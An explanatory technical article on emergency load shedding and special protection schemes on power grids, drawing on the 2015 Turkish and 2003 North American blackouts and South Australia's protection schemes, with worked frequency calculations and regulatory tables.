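# Emergency load shedding and special protection schemes: least-harm fallbacks on power grids

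## Why can a power grid not simply stop when something goes wrong?

A power grid is a network of power stations, high-voltage lines and local distribution lines that supplies all its customers at once. Emergency load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some of those customers when the grid has lost so much supply that it would otherwise fail for everybody. Automatic relays usually do this because there is no time for anyone to give an order. Engineers combine load shedding with special protection schemes, which detect a specific dangerous condition and take pre-planned action across the grid, and with controlled islanding, which splits a failing grid into parts that can each survive. Load shedding harms the people it cuts off, but engineers accept that harm to prevent the whole grid from failing.

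### Balance, frequency and inertia

Two physical facts make a grid hard to run, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 final report on a failure that blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Storing electricity in large quantities is uneconomical, so power stations have to produce it at the instant customers use it. Alternating current also divides among all the paths open to it, and the equipment to steer it along a chosen route is too expensive for general use. Batteries have become cheaper since 2004, but a battery only adds another supplier, or another customer while it charges, so the power entering the grid must still equal the power leaving it at every moment.

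Grid frequency shows whether supply matches demand. It is the rate at which the alternating current cycles, nominally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. The speed of the spinning generators sets the frequency, and all the generators on one grid turn in step. They slow down when demand exceeds supply, which lowers the frequency, and speed up when supply exceeds demand. A relay in any substation can therefore detect a shortage hundreds of kilometres away by measuring the local frequency, without a message from a control room.

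Frequency takes time to fall because heavy spinning machines resist changes of speed. Engineers call the energy stored in that rotation inertia. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, works through an example with thirty identical generators. Each produces 1,000 megawatts (MW), and together they serve a demand of 30,000 MW, about the average for Florida. When one generator fails, customers still draw 30,000 MW, and the missing 1,000 MW comes from the rotation of the other twenty-nine, about 34 MW from each. Each machine gives up a little under 1% of its stored energy in the first second, and frequency drops to about 59.7 hertz. After about two seconds it reaches 59.5 hertz, the level at which relays in most of the United States begin to disconnect customers.

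So the surviving power stations have about two seconds to raise their output. Governors, devices that respond to a generator's speed, open valves to admit more steam or water, but valves and turbines take time to respond, and only stations running below full output can add power. In the same example, with some allowance for motors that draw less power as they slow, a loss of 2,000 MW leaves about one second and a loss of 500 MW leaves more than six. A grid twice as large, with twice the spinning mass, has much longer to respond to the same loss. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently add inertia, but Denholm and colleagues point out that they can respond to a falling frequency many times faster than mechanical equipment.

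### Voltage, and why generators disconnect

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the network, also has to stay within limits. It depends on reactive power, the energy that alternating current supplies to the electric and magnetic fields in and around motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power does not turn machinery by itself, but voltage falls in a region that runs short of it. Heavily loaded lines can carry reactive power only over short distances, so distant power stations can do little to help, and in extreme cases voltage collapses. Too much voltage can break through insulation and cause arcs. Overvoltage brought down the grids of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which was a first for Europe according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators.

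Large generators are expensive and easily damaged when the grid is disturbed. Abnormal frequency causes vibrations that can harm turbine blades, and a generator that falls out of step with its neighbours can also be damaged. Relays therefore disconnect, or "trip", a generator when frequency or voltage leaves a set range. This protects the owner's machine, but when the grid is short of supply, every generator that trips on low frequency deepens the shortage and pushes frequency lower for the rest. Grid rules try to balance the owner's interest against the grid's by specifying how long a generator must stay connected. Turkey's code, for example, required at least ten minutes between 47.5 and 48 hertz and an hour between 48.5 and 49.

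Relays can also disconnect healthy lines. A short circuit produces high current and low voltage, and relays trip a line when they measure that combination. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explains that a badly disturbed grid produces the same readings on healthy lines, and that the relays in common use cannot distinguish a short circuit from a wider disturbance. Each line that trips shifts its flow to others, which may trip in turn. A series of disconnections in which each one causes the next is called a cascade.

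### Twelve seconds in Turkey

The *Report on Blackout in Turkey on 31st March 2015* (2015), issued by ENTSO-E and the Turkish transmission operator TEIAS, reconstructs one cascade line by line. The blackout happened on a normal working day with no extreme weather. The hydroelectric stations in the east were running at full load because of spring river flows, while many stations in the west, nearer the big cities, were idle. About 4,700 MW was flowing from east to west. Four long lines in the middle of that corridor were out of service, three because of construction work, as were all the series capacitors, which make a long line behave electrically like a shorter one.

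At 09:36:09 a relay tripped the line between Kursunlu and Osmanca, although the line had no short circuit. It was carrying 1,127 MW, much more than usual. Its current had stayed at about 1,800 amperes for two seconds, and one element of the relay was set to act at that level. The operations department did not know about this setting.

The flow shifted to the remaining lines, and the generators in the east began to run ahead of those in the west. As currents rose and voltages fell, relays disconnected the other lines. The second line tripped 1.6 seconds after the first and the eighth at 1.9 seconds, which split Turkey's grid in two.

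The western grid had been serving 21,870 MW of demand and had just lost 4,700 MW of supply, or 21%. About a second later, the three lines to Bulgaria and Greece also tripped, which kept the disturbance out of the rest of Europe but deprived western Turkey of another 500 MW of imports. As frequency fell from 49 to 48.4 hertz, under-frequency relays disconnected about 4,800 MW of customers, and a special protection scheme cut 377 MW more. Together they removed roughly 5,200 MW of demand, about equal to the supply lost, and frequency steadied for a few seconds. Then generators began to trip at frequencies above 47.5 hertz, although the grid code required them to stay connected at those frequencies for at least ten minutes. Gas-fired plants at Adapazari, Gebze and Izmir, with a combined output of about 3,600 MW, tripped within about two seconds of one another. By then the relays had shed all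 the load they could, and the western grid collapsed.

The east started with the opposite problem. It was generating 4,700 MW more than its demand of 11,080 MW, and its frequency rose by about one hertz per second to 52.3 hertz. The high frequency caused about 14,000 MW of generation to trip, roughly three times the surplus. This left the east short of power too, and it collapsed at a frequency below 47 hertz.

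All of Turkey was dark twelve seconds after the first line tripped. The blackout affected 76 million people, according to *How 76 million people were hit by Turkey's worst blackout since 1999* in Hürriyet Daily News.

### Restarting a dead grid

A grid that collapses in seconds takes hours to restore, partly because most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. After a total blackout, the operators must begin with the few stations that can start without an outside supply, which engineers call a black start. A small station energises a line to a larger one, the larger one starts, and the operators reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the running generators to carry. They do this in several places at once and then join the restored islands, which they can do only when the frequencies on the two sides match. The operators must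 keep supply equal to demand throughout, on a grid with few machines running and therefore little inertia to absorb a mistake.

TEIAS had a plan that divided the country into nine islands, each with at least three routes for restoring power. A line from Bulgaria also began to feed the European side of Turkey eighteen minutes after the collapse. Even so, the operators had restored only 20% of demand by noon, 50% by 14:30, 80% by 16:12 and 95% by 18:30. Two minutes later, another line tripped and Turkey separated from the European grid again for about four minutes. During the restoration, the operators had switched off a special protection scheme in the Black Sea region to avoid unnecessary trips.

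Turkey recovered faster than North America did after its 2003 blackout. That blackout affected an estimated 50 million people, left parts of the United States without power for two days, and led to rotating outages in parts of Ontario for more than a week, according to the Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

ENTSO-E described the effects of the blackout in Turkey as minor, since most critical infrastructure had its own emergency supply and mobile networks and airports kept working. That judgement comes from grid operators reporting on a grid failure, and it concerns an outage of about nine hours in mild weather. It suggests that the harm from a blackout depends heavily on how long the power is off and who has backup power.

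### The layers of defence

Engineers arrange a grid's defences so that those that do not disrupt customers come first. The first is the N-1 rule, which requires operators to run the grid in normal operation so that the sudden loss of its most important generator or line leaves everything else within its limits. After such a loss, operators must prepare the grid for the next one, and North American policy in 2004 gave them thirty minutes. In a few places, such as dense cities or routes where two lines share the same towers, they prepare for two losses at once.

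The N-1 rule is only as reliable as the calculations used to check it. Before the Turkish blackout, the national control centre had reportedly checked that no single loss would overload another line. The check covered steady flows but not whether east and west would stay synchronised afterwards. ENTSO-E concluded that the grid was not N-1 secure in that respect. The checks also used hourly snapshots, although demand that morning was climbing at one of its fastest rates of the day.

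Reserves come next. They consist of generators already running below full output, whose governors can raise it within seconds, and further capacity that operators bring in over the following minutes. They suit the loss of one large power station, but not the loss of a fifth of supply in under two seconds.

Special protection schemes cover foreseen dangers that reserves would be too slow or too small to meet. The scheme on Turkey's border measured the flow on the lines to Bulgaria and Greece. It could disconnect up to three blocks of customers, about 500 MW each at peak load, to stop a sudden loss in Turkey from pulling a surge of power across the Balkans. ENTSO-E judged that the scheme lacked the capacity to hold the connection that morning.

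The next step is under-frequency load shedding, which needs no diagnosis because the relays respond to falling frequency whatever its cause. ENTSO-E thought Turkey would have needed to shed more load to make up for the generators that disconnected early. It also warned that bigger cuts can disturb voltage, and it doubted whether existing schemes could save a grid from imbalances as large as those of 31 March.

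If the grid cannot stay whole, parts of it may survive alone. In 2003 the north-eastern grid broke into unplanned islands. Most of New England and the Canadian Maritime Provinces kept power because they had enough generation and automatic load shedding corrected the remaining imbalance. Controlled islanding aims for the same result by choosing where the grid splits. Restoration is the final layer, used when the others have failed. The layers do not always act in this order. Turkey's grid, for example, had split in two before the first under-frequency relay disconnected any customers.

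### A harmless stop and a least-harm fallback

Many machines are safe when switched off. If a hand crosses the guard of a factory press, the controller stops the ram, and the worst result is lost production. If a lift loses power, brakes hold the car and the passengers wait for someone to let them out. The harm from stopping is small and hardly grows with time, so the designer can have the machine stop whenever anything looks wrong, even if some of the alarms are false.

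Individual parts of a grid can stop safely. Tripping early protects a generator's turbine blades from damage, and tripping a line keeps it from overheating. Together, such trips caused the Turkish blackout, though they are probably also why operators could restart the same machines that afternoon. But when the whole grid shuts down, water supply, heating, communications, transport and much else stop too, except where there is backup power.

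Doing nothing when lines fail is no better. The 2003 cascade began slowly, with power flows settling after each line was lost in Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in simulations that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, had it been in place there, might have removed enough demand to reduce or eliminate the overloads that spread the failure. The investigators hedged this result, but it gives an idea of the trade-off between cutting power to some customers in north-east Ohio and losing it for tens of millions of people across two countries.

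A least-harm fallback is the action a controller takes when it can no longer meet its normal requirements and every option, including inaction and shutdown, harms someone. Its designers choose the action they expect to do the least harm. Unlike a harmless stop, a fallback does harm when it is triggered by mistake. A relay that sheds load on a false alarm cuts off people's power needlessly, so designers cannot simply make it as sensitive as possible. They also have to decide in advance how to weigh one harm against another, because a grid can collapse in ten seconds, too fast for anyone to decide during the emergency.

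A least-harm fallback is the action expected to do the least harm, and that expectation can be wrong. In western Turkey, relays disconnected more than a fifth of demand, but everyone else lost power a few seconds later anyway.

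## How does under-frequency load shedding decide when and how much to cut?

In 2015, relays disconnected more than a fifth of western Turkey's demand without measuring how much supply the grid had lost. Each relay compared the frequency at its own substation with a preset threshold. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS), which European rules call low-frequency demand disconnection, sets the size of the cut in stages. One group of relays disconnects a block of customers, and if frequency keeps falling, the next group disconnects another.

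### From measurement to open breaker

A UFLS relay usually sits in a substation and controls the circuit breaker, a heavy switch, on one or more feeders, the distribution lines that each serve a neighbourhood or a large site. The relay measures frequency by timing the cycles of the voltage. A cycle lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 hertz and only about 0.4 milliseconds longer at 49 hertz, so a reliable reading takes several cycles.

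The relay compares this reading with its set point, for example 49.0 hertz, and starts a timer if the reading is lower. If frequency recovers before the timer runs out, the timer resets. Otherwise the relay sends a trip signal, the breaker opens, and everyone on the feeder loses power. The power usually stays off until the grid's operators have enough supply to restore it.

Even with the timer set to zero, measuring the frequency and opening the breaker take time. ENTSO-E's *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014), a simulation study for Europe's common rules, recommended that the two steps together take 150 milliseconds or less, and never more than 300.

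Engineers give different feeders different set points, which divides the scheme into stages. If the first stage removes too little demand, frequency keeps falling until it reaches the second set point.

### How fast frequency falls

The time available for all this depends on the size of the shortage and on the grid's inertia:

rate of change of frequency = nominal frequency × power deficit ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

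The power deficit is the gap between demand and supply. Engineers measure the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), and one gigawatt-second can cover a deficit of one gigawatt (GW) for one second. A spinning machine's energy grows with the square of its speed, so when it gives up 1% of its energy, it slows by only about 0.5%, as in the example by Denholm and colleagues.

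If a 50-hertz grid with 30 GW of demand and 120 GW·s of stored energy suddenly loses 6 GW of supply, its frequency falls at 50 × 6 ÷ (2 × 120) = 1.25 hertz per second. This calculation ignores reserves and the slight fall in demand as motors slow down. Without load shedding, frequency would take two seconds to reach 47.5 hertz, below which European generators no longer have to stay connected.

Suppose this grid has six stages, each covering 5% of demand, or 1.5 GW. Their set points run from 49.0 down to 48.0 hertz in steps of 0.2, and each breaker opens 0.2 seconds after frequency falls below its set point.

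| Time after the loss | Event | Frequency | Remaining deficit | Rate of fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 GW of supply fails | 50.00 Hz | 6.0 GW | 1.25 Hz/s |
| 1.00 s | Stage 1 opens | 48.75 Hz | 4.5 GW | 0.94 Hz/s |
| 1.16 s | Stage 2 opens | 48.60 Hz | 3.0 GW | 0.63 Hz/s |
| 1.36 s | Stage 3 opens | 48.48 Hz | 1.5 GW | 0.31 Hz/s |
| 1.80 s | Stage 4 opens | 48.34 Hz | 0 | 0 |

Four stages remove exactly 6 GW, and frequency stops falling near 48.34 hertz, above the fifth set point. Each stage slows the fall, which gives the next one more time to work. But frequency passes 48.8 hertz before the first breaker opens, so the second stage has already started before the first has any effect.

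This overlap causes trouble when inertia is low. With half the stored energy, frequency falls at 2.5 hertz per second and has passed three set points by the time the first breaker opens, at 0.6 seconds. The fourth stage closes the deficit at about 0.85 seconds. By then frequency has fallen to 48.19 hertz, just below the fifth set point, which has started the fifth timer. At 1.04 seconds the fifth stage disconnects another 1.5 GW of customers, although supply and demand are already in balance.

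The fifth stage trips by a margin of less than a hundredth of a hertz. Modern relays are accurate to about three hundredths, according to ENTSO-E, so on a real grid some fifth-stage relays would probably trip and others would not. Speed matters more than accuracy here. If the breakers opened after 0.15 seconds instead of 0.2, frequency would stop falling at 48.29 hertz and the fifth stage would not trip.

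A real grid would do somewhat better than the one in this example. ENTSO-E assumed that demand falls by 2% for each hertz that frequency drops, or about 0.6 GW per hertz here, and generators with spare capacity would raise their output. The example ends with supply and demand balanced but the frequency stuck at 48.34 hertz. Returning to 50 hertz takes a surplus of supply, either from reserves or from cutting slightly more demand than the deficit, so a small excess of shedding has some use.

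### Why Europe's relays act between 49 and 48 hertz

ENTSO-E's study explains most of Europe's settings. The first stage disconnects load at 49.0 hertz, which gives reserves a full hertz in which to stop the fall on their own. Load disconnection is the last response in the sequence described in ENTSO-E's *Demand Response*, after generators have adjusted their output and flexible customers their demand. The first set point must also be below the frequency at which pumped-storage plants stop pumping, for example 49.3 hertz. These plants use electricity to pump water uphill, and stopping their pumps doesn't harm people the way cutting power to a neighbourhood does.

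The last stage acts at 48.0 hertz, which leaves half a hertz before generators may disconnect. Individual operators can use some of that margin for extra stages, especially after the grid has split into islands.

For the stages in between, ENTSO-E simulated fifteen plans against supply losses of 1% to 60%, at high and low demand, with and without large amounts of wind and solar power. A plan passed if frequency settled within 0.1 hertz of 50 after forty seconds and never rose to 50.2 hertz on the way.

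Plans with unequal steps did badly in the simulations. Starting with a small step and making each one larger spares customers in mild emergencies, but the first step was often too weak to bring frequency back after a modest loss, and the later steps cut too much if frequency reached them. Starting with large steps sent frequency too high after small losses, which are the most common kind. Four equal steps of 12.5% each also overshot in every high-demand case.

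The best plans had eight or ten equal steps and could cut 40% to 50% of demand in total. Plans with a smaller total could not recover from large losses, and those with a larger total tended to overshoot. Relay accuracy limits the number of steps, because set points closer together than about 0.1 hertz come near the limits of what relays can distinguish. A spacing of 0.2 hertz suits the recommended 150-millisecond delay quite well. In the worked example, frequency falls by 0.19 hertz during that delay, so the first stage can act just before frequency reaches the second set point.

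These results depend on the accuracy of the model, which treated the whole continent as a single machine with one frequency. The model matched the recording of a disturbance in November 2006, but it left out voltage differences and the possibility that the grid splits. ENTSO-E warned that in a few cases load shedding does not prevent a blackout.

The study also found that the existing national settings fitted together poorly. ENTSO-E added them up and estimated that 13% of the continent's demand would disconnect at 49.0 hertz and less than 1% more at 48.9. The combined scheme worked, but frequency ended too high after small losses and too low after large ones.

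*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) set common legal limits for load shedding, and its technical requirements for load shedding applied from December 2022. Its annex sets different values for each of four grids that run at their own frequency.

| Grid | First required stage | Last required stage | Total cut by the last stage | Fewest steps | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 49.0 Hz, 5% | 48.0 Hz | 45% | 6 | 10% |
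| Nordic | 48.7–48.8 Hz, 5% | 48.0 Hz | 30% | 2 | 15% |
| Great Britain | 48.8 Hz, 5% | 48.0 Hz | 50% | 4 | 10% |
| Ireland | 48.85 Hz, 6% | 48.5 Hz | 60% | 6 | 12% |

The percentages refer to each country's total load. Operators may deviate from the target at a given frequency by up to 7 percentage points in Continental Europe and Ireland and up to 10 in the other two. The Continental values closely follow ENTSO-E's simulations. Ireland's grid is much smaller, so the failure of one power station or cable removes a larger share of its supply. This probably explains why its relays must be able to cut so much load within about a third of a hertz.

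### The North American approach

In North America, a load-shedding scheme must pass a test in which planners simulate a shortage of up to 25% of demand in each part of the grid that could become an island. *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (PRC-006), a standard from NERC, the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, sets this test. The version that took effect in April 2021 does not explain the choice of 25%. For comparison, western Turkey had lost about 24% of its supply, counting the imports from Bulgaria and Greece, when its relays began to act.

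In the simulation, frequency must not fall below 58.0 hertz in the first two seconds. The limit then rises gradually to about 58.4 hertz after ten seconds and 58.85 after a minute. From then on, frequency must be at least 59.3 hertz. These limits are 0.2 hertz above a second curve for generators, which starts at 57.8 hertz, so generators that trip only below that curve should still be running at the lowest frequency the scheme allows. If a larger power station has relays that trip it earlier, the planners must include those settings in the simulation.

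Early trips of this kind caused the Turkish scheme to fail. A simulation in which every generator complied with the grid code would have shown the western grid surviving.

NERC leaves the set points to regional planners. SERC, its counterpart for the south-eastern United States, gave the details in a regional standard that federal regulators approved in 2012. That version required relays to be able to shed at least 30% of peak demand in three or more stages. The first stage had to act between 59.3 and 59.5 hertz and the last no lower than 58.4 hertz, with 0.2 to 0.5 hertz between neighbouring set points.

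SERC also required a delay of at least six cycles, or a tenth of a second, between frequency reaching the set point and the trip signal, so that relays would not react to brief swings. The European Commission instead told operators to avoid adding any deliberate delay to the equipment's own operating time. The two rules differ less than they appear to, because SERC's six cycles include the relay's measuring time. A longer delay protects customers from false alarms but makes over-shedding more likely in a real emergency, as the low-inertia example shows.

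### How designers limit over-shedding

Cutting too much demand leaves some people without power unnecessarily. It can also push frequency so high that generators and solar panels disconnect and create a new shortage, as in eastern Turkey. NERC therefore also sets upper limits on frequency in the simulation, starting at 61.8 hertz for the first four seconds and falling to 60.7 hertz after thirty seconds.

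Moderate losses can cause more overshoot than large ones. In the worked example with full inertia, if the grid loses 5 GW instead of 6, three stages remove 4.5 GW and leave a deficit of 0.5 GW. Unless reserves cover it, frequency falls slowly to 48.4 hertz and the fourth stage cuts 1.5 GW, which is 1 GW more than needed. Earlier simulations had shown the worst overshoot at shortages of 13% and 22%, so SERC required simulations at those levels as well as at 25%.

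Smaller steps reduce the possible excess, but a feeder is usually the smallest unit that the relays can disconnect. SERC put a typical feeder at 8 to 10 megavolt-amperes, roughly 8 to 10 megawatts (MW). A utility with 100 MW of demand therefore has about ten feeders, and one feeder is enough for a 10% step. Utilities smaller than that could do all their shedding in one stage.

Demand on a feeder also changes with the hour and season, so a stage that cuts 10% of demand at the peak may cut a different share on a spring night. SERC allowed each stage to range from 1 percentage point below its target to 3 points above it, measured at the previous year's peak. The larger allowance above the target suggests that its engineers were more worried about cutting too little than too much.

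Sometimes the stages stop the fall but frequency stays low. Some schemes therefore include a slower stage with a high set point, which disconnects a little more demand if frequency has not recovered after a second or longer. Hydro-Québec has one at 59.0 hertz. The general NERC rule requires frequency to settle at 59.3 hertz or higher, but Québec obtained an exception that allows 59.0. According to the standard's rationale, raising the threshold to 59.3 would have disconnected customers frequently without making the grid more reliable.

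Disconnecting many customers at once can also raise voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. NERC limits the ratio of voltage to frequency at generators and their transformers, because a high ratio overheats their iron cores. Where the shedding scheme calls for it, transmission line owners must also switch equipment automatically to lower the voltage.

### When a feeder has rooftop solar

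A relay can only remove the net demand on its feeder, which is the customers' consumption minus what their solar panels produce. If customers use 8 MW at night, opening the feeder's breaker relieves the grid of 8 MW. If they use the same amount at midday while their panels produce 5 MW, opening the breaker disconnects the same homes but relieves the grid of only 3 MW. If the panels produce 10 MW, the feeder is sending 2 MW to the grid, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse.

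South Australia reached this point early. *Distributed PV Integration*, by Ho and Riesz of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), reports that at 13:36 on 7 November 2020 the whole scheme had only 12 MW of net demand available to cut. Without the large sites connected directly to the transmission network, the total was about minus 60 MW, and around half of the distribution network's frequency stages were feeding power into the grid. Ho and Riesz estimate that the scheme needs 800 to 1,200 MW to work properly.

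The panels themselves could have disconnected just as the relays started to act. Almost 1,200 MW of rooftop solar was running at the time, and a 2016 survey of manufacturers' settings had found that 10% to 15% of installed systems disconnect when frequency falls to 49 hertz, so up to 180 MW of supply might have been lost. South Australia's only synchronous connection to the other states was then a single double-circuit link, and the state had separated from them about once every two years over the previous decade.

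Dynamic arming, also called reverse-power blocking, prevents relays from disconnecting feeders that are sending power to the grid. Each relay also measures the direction of power flow on its feeder, and it is armed to trip at its set point only while the feeder is drawing power. Disconnecting such a feeder while it is sending power would deepen the shortage and black out its customers for no benefit.

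Ho and Riesz expected that without dynamic arming the scheme's net demand could fall as low as minus 470 MW by 2025, and that dynamic arming could raise that by up to 620 MW. AEMO and the local distribution company introduced dynamic arming in May 2021, according to AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand*. By the end of that year, the state's Office of the Technical Regulator had included it in its *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021). After the Iberian blackout of April 2025, investigators also recommended load-shedding schemes that take account of local solar power, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* mentions reverse-power blocking as one way to do this.

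But dynamic arming does not add any demand that can be cut. South Australia added about 200 MW of new load to its scheme, but Ho and Riesz still expected all the measures together to restore no more than 250 MW at the worst times. A relay that checks only the direction of flow will also trip a feeder that is drawing almost nothing, which blacks out a neighbourhood but barely helps the grid. EU law addresses part of this problem by not counting a stage that disconnects no net demand.

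A more precise scheme would disconnect customers' appliances but leave their solar panels running. AEMO has studied relays at three levels in Victoria: on the 66-kilovolt lines that supply whole districts, on 22-kilovolt feeders, and at individual homes through smart meters. Blocking a relay on a 66-kilovolt line is imprecise because the line may carry some feeders that are exporting power and others that are not. A device at each home could in principle separate the appliances from the panels, but a very large number of sites would need the equipment for a rare emergency.

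### Estimating the deficit from the rate of fall

Fixed stages discover the size of the shortage only as frequency drops. An adaptive scheme tries to calculate it at the start by turning the equation round:

power deficit = 2 × stored kinetic energy × rate of change of frequency ÷ nominal frequency

In the worked example, a fall of 1.25 hertz per second on a grid with 120 GW·s gives a deficit of 6 GW. If the scheme disconnected all 6 GW of load when the first breakers opened, frequency would stop falling at 48.75 hertz instead of 48.34, and the total cut would be the same.

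The calculation needs an accurate figure for the grid's stored energy, which changes as power stations start and stop. Suppose the controller assumes 120 GW·s on a day when the grid has only 60. The same loss of 6 GW now makes frequency fall at 2.5 hertz per second, and the controller calculates a deficit of 12 GW. It cuts off twice as many customers as necessary and probably drives frequency dangerously high. Fixed stages also cut too much at low inertia, but only by 1.5 GW in this example.

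The rate of change is also harder to measure than frequency itself. A nearby short circuit can disturb the voltage and briefly produce a steep reading, even though the grid has lost no supply. Averaging over a longer period removes such readings but uses up the time that the scheme was meant to save. In 2014 ENTSO-E thought that only operators who regularly import a large share of their power should use the rate of change.

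EU law lets relays respond to the rate of change of frequency as a supplement to the fixed stages, but only while frequency is still above the first required stage and is falling faster than it would after the largest loss that the reserves can handle. These conditions limit the method to severe events, in which waiting for the first stage would waste time. The operator must also show that the measure is necessary and send the regulator a report on it within 30 days of introducing it.

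South Australia also adapts to changing conditions by limiting how much power it could lose. Since October 2020, AEMO has calculated in real time how much power the state may safely import over its link to the east. The calculation uses the net demand that relays could shed at that moment, rooftop solar output, the inertia of the state's generators, and the batteries and other sources that can respond quickly. On a sunny day with little net demand to shed, the limit goes down, so that losing the link would cause a smaller deficit. Ho and Riesz report that, in simulations of 2020 conditions, this limit and a related one together removed every case in which a cascade was likely and most of the cases with a high risk of complications. However, the state sometimes forgoes imports in normal operation to make up for weaker load shedding.

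### Shedding load when voltage falls

A region can run short of reactive power even when the grid as a whole has enough generation. Voltage in the region then falls while frequency stays normal, so frequency relays don't act. Under-voltage load shedding measures, compares, waits and trips in the same way as under-frequency load shedding (UFLS), but it responds to voltage. Location matters far more than in UFLS, because cutting a megawatt of demand anywhere on a connected grid helps frequency about equally, while low voltage in one city calls for cuts in or near that city. A scheme of this kind might have contained the 2003 blackout in Ohio.

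The delay is also harder to choose, because voltage drops during an ordinary short circuit and recovers when relays clear the fault. An under-voltage relay has to wait long enough for such dips to pass.

European operators can combine this kind of shedding with tap-changer blocking, which disconnects nobody. Tap changers are devices on many transformers that keep customers' voltage steady when the voltage on the high-voltage network falls. This helps customers but harms a weak grid, because their demand returns to normal and draws more current through lines that are already under strain. The European Commission requires operators to be able to block the tap changers unless a study shows that this is unnecessary. Blocking them lowers customers' voltage for a while, which reduces demand a little.

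When voltage is too high, as in Iberia in 2025, load shedding is the wrong remedy, since removing demand tends to raise it further.

### Rotating outages

Operators order rotating outages when they expect a shortage that reserves will not cover. Frequency may still be close to normal, and the outages are meant to keep it there by reducing demand before another failure turns the shortage into an emergency. Under the EU regulation, the transmission operator tells each distribution company how many megawatts to disconnect, and the company must do so without undue delay. The same procedure can relieve overloaded lines or low voltage. Because people give these orders, they take minutes to carry out, which is far too slow for the deficits that UFLS must handle.

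A shortage of this kind can last for hours, so the distribution company rotates the outages among its customers. It opens the breakers on one group of feeders, and when their turn is over it disconnects a second group and reconnects the first. The total load disconnected stays roughly constant. UFLS does not rotate outages, so the feeders whose relays tripped stay off until the operators restore them.

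People can also cut too much, as The New Daily's *SA load shedding was excessive* (2017) reported after a heatwave in South Australia that February. Demand had reached a record, wind power was below forecast, several generators were out of service, and both links to Victoria were over their operating limits. AEMO ordered a cut, and the distribution company disconnected more customers than AEMO had asked. AEMO ordered power restored 27 minutes later, before the outages had to be rotated among customers.

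A feeder that is already off in a rotating outage cannot be shed by UFLS if frequency suddenly falls, so operators usually try to leave feeders with UFLS relays out of the rotation. In a deep shortage, customers on the remaining feeders therefore lose power for longer or more often.

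## How do special protection schemes act before the grid starts to fail?

Under-frequency relays cannot act until frequency has fallen, and some failures leave them too little time. In September 2016, South Australia lost its link to Victoria during a storm, and the whole state lost power. Losing the link left the state about 1,000 MW short, with only 3 GW·s of energy in its spinning machines. With these figures, the formula for the rate of change of frequency gives a fall of roughly 8 hertz per second. AEMO's *2018 Power System Frequency Risk Review* (2018) estimates that the state's relays could cope with losing the link only if frequency fell no faster than about 3 hertz per second.

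Special protection schemes are meant to prevent grid separation. While an ordinary relay disconnects a faulty line to protect that line, a special protection scheme often disconnects healthy equipment, sometimes hundreds of kilometres from the fault, to protect the rest of the grid.

### Event-based and response-based triggers

An event-based scheme acts when a specific event occurs, such as both circuits of a named line opening. It can start within a fraction of a second, before frequency or voltage has moved far, but it responds only to the events on its list. A response-based scheme acts when a measured quantity, such as the power flowing over a link, crosses a limit. It can respond to failures that nobody listed, but it has to wait until they affect that quantity and distinguish their effects from harmless swings.

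A scheme in Queensland shows the event-based kind at its simplest. Two lines between Calvale and Halys carry power from the centre of the state to the south. If both trip under heavy load, their flow shifts to the remaining lines, and the two regions may separate. The centre would then have too much generation and the south too little. To prevent this, the scheme trips generators at the Callide power stations in the centre. An arming table sets the number in advance:

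| Southward flow before the failure | Action if both lines trip |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,100 MW | None |
| Above 1,100 MW and below 1,400 MW | Trip one generator |
| 1,400 MW or more | Trip two generators |

Tripping a generator does not directly cut off any customers, so it usually does less harm than load shedding if other power stations can replace its output. Arming also reduces the harm from false alarms, because the scheme stays inactive when flows are low enough for the grid to survive without it. In March 2014 both lines tripped while flow was low and the scheme was not armed, and no customers lost power.

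The table has limits, though. AEMO found that the scheme might not prevent separation at flows above about 1,700 MW, although the lines could carry up to 2,100 MW. The benefit of tripping a generator also depends on how much power it was producing at the time.

### South Australia's scheme, stage by stage

After the 2016 blackout, ElectraNet, which runs South Australia's transmission network, built a response-based scheme called the System Integrity Protection Scheme to protect the Heywood link to Victoria. When generators in South Australia fail, replacement power immediately starts to flow in over this link. If the flow grows too large, the state's generators fall out of step with the rest of eastern Australia and the link disconnects. This happened four times between 1999 and 2016, taking between 0.7 and 2.8 seconds each time.

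The scheme began operating in December 2017 and added batteries a year later. *SA Energy Transformation RIT-T Special Protection Scheme*, a report for ElectraNet (Dayal, 2019), gives the timings, and AEMO's review describes the triggers.

| Stage | Trigger | Action | Time from detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports rise faster than any foreseeable increase in demand could explain, or pass a set level | Batteries inject power | About 500 milliseconds for full output |
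| 2 | Relays detect an unstable power swing, or imports exceed 950 MW | Nine sites lose supply, 170 to 250 MW in total | Under 100 milliseconds |
| 3 | Relays detect that the state has fallen out of step | Breakers open the Heywood link | Not given |

The batteries respond more slowly than the breakers, but they are triggered much earlier, so they have usually finished responding before the load-shedding trigger is reached. In some events, their power is enough to avoid cutting off any customers. The scheme signals the batteries to stop once the flow settles below 550 MW.

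In stage 2, a pair of relays at Tailem Bend substation measures voltage and current to detect generators starting to fall out of step. The 950 MW flow limit is a backup in case those relays are late or fail. Flow alone is a poor predictor of separation. In three of the four earlier separations, the link opened before the flow reached 950 MW, once at 825 MW, but in March 2017 it stayed connected at 963 MW.

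The nine sites are in regional South Australia and connect directly to the transmission network. Dayal's criteria for choosing which load to disconnect include the size of each block, whether it has a fast communication link, and how much disconnecting it would help the grid. Engineers should also avoid sensitive and critical customers and prefer load they can restore within 30 minutes to an hour. The state government and its technical regulator approved the list.

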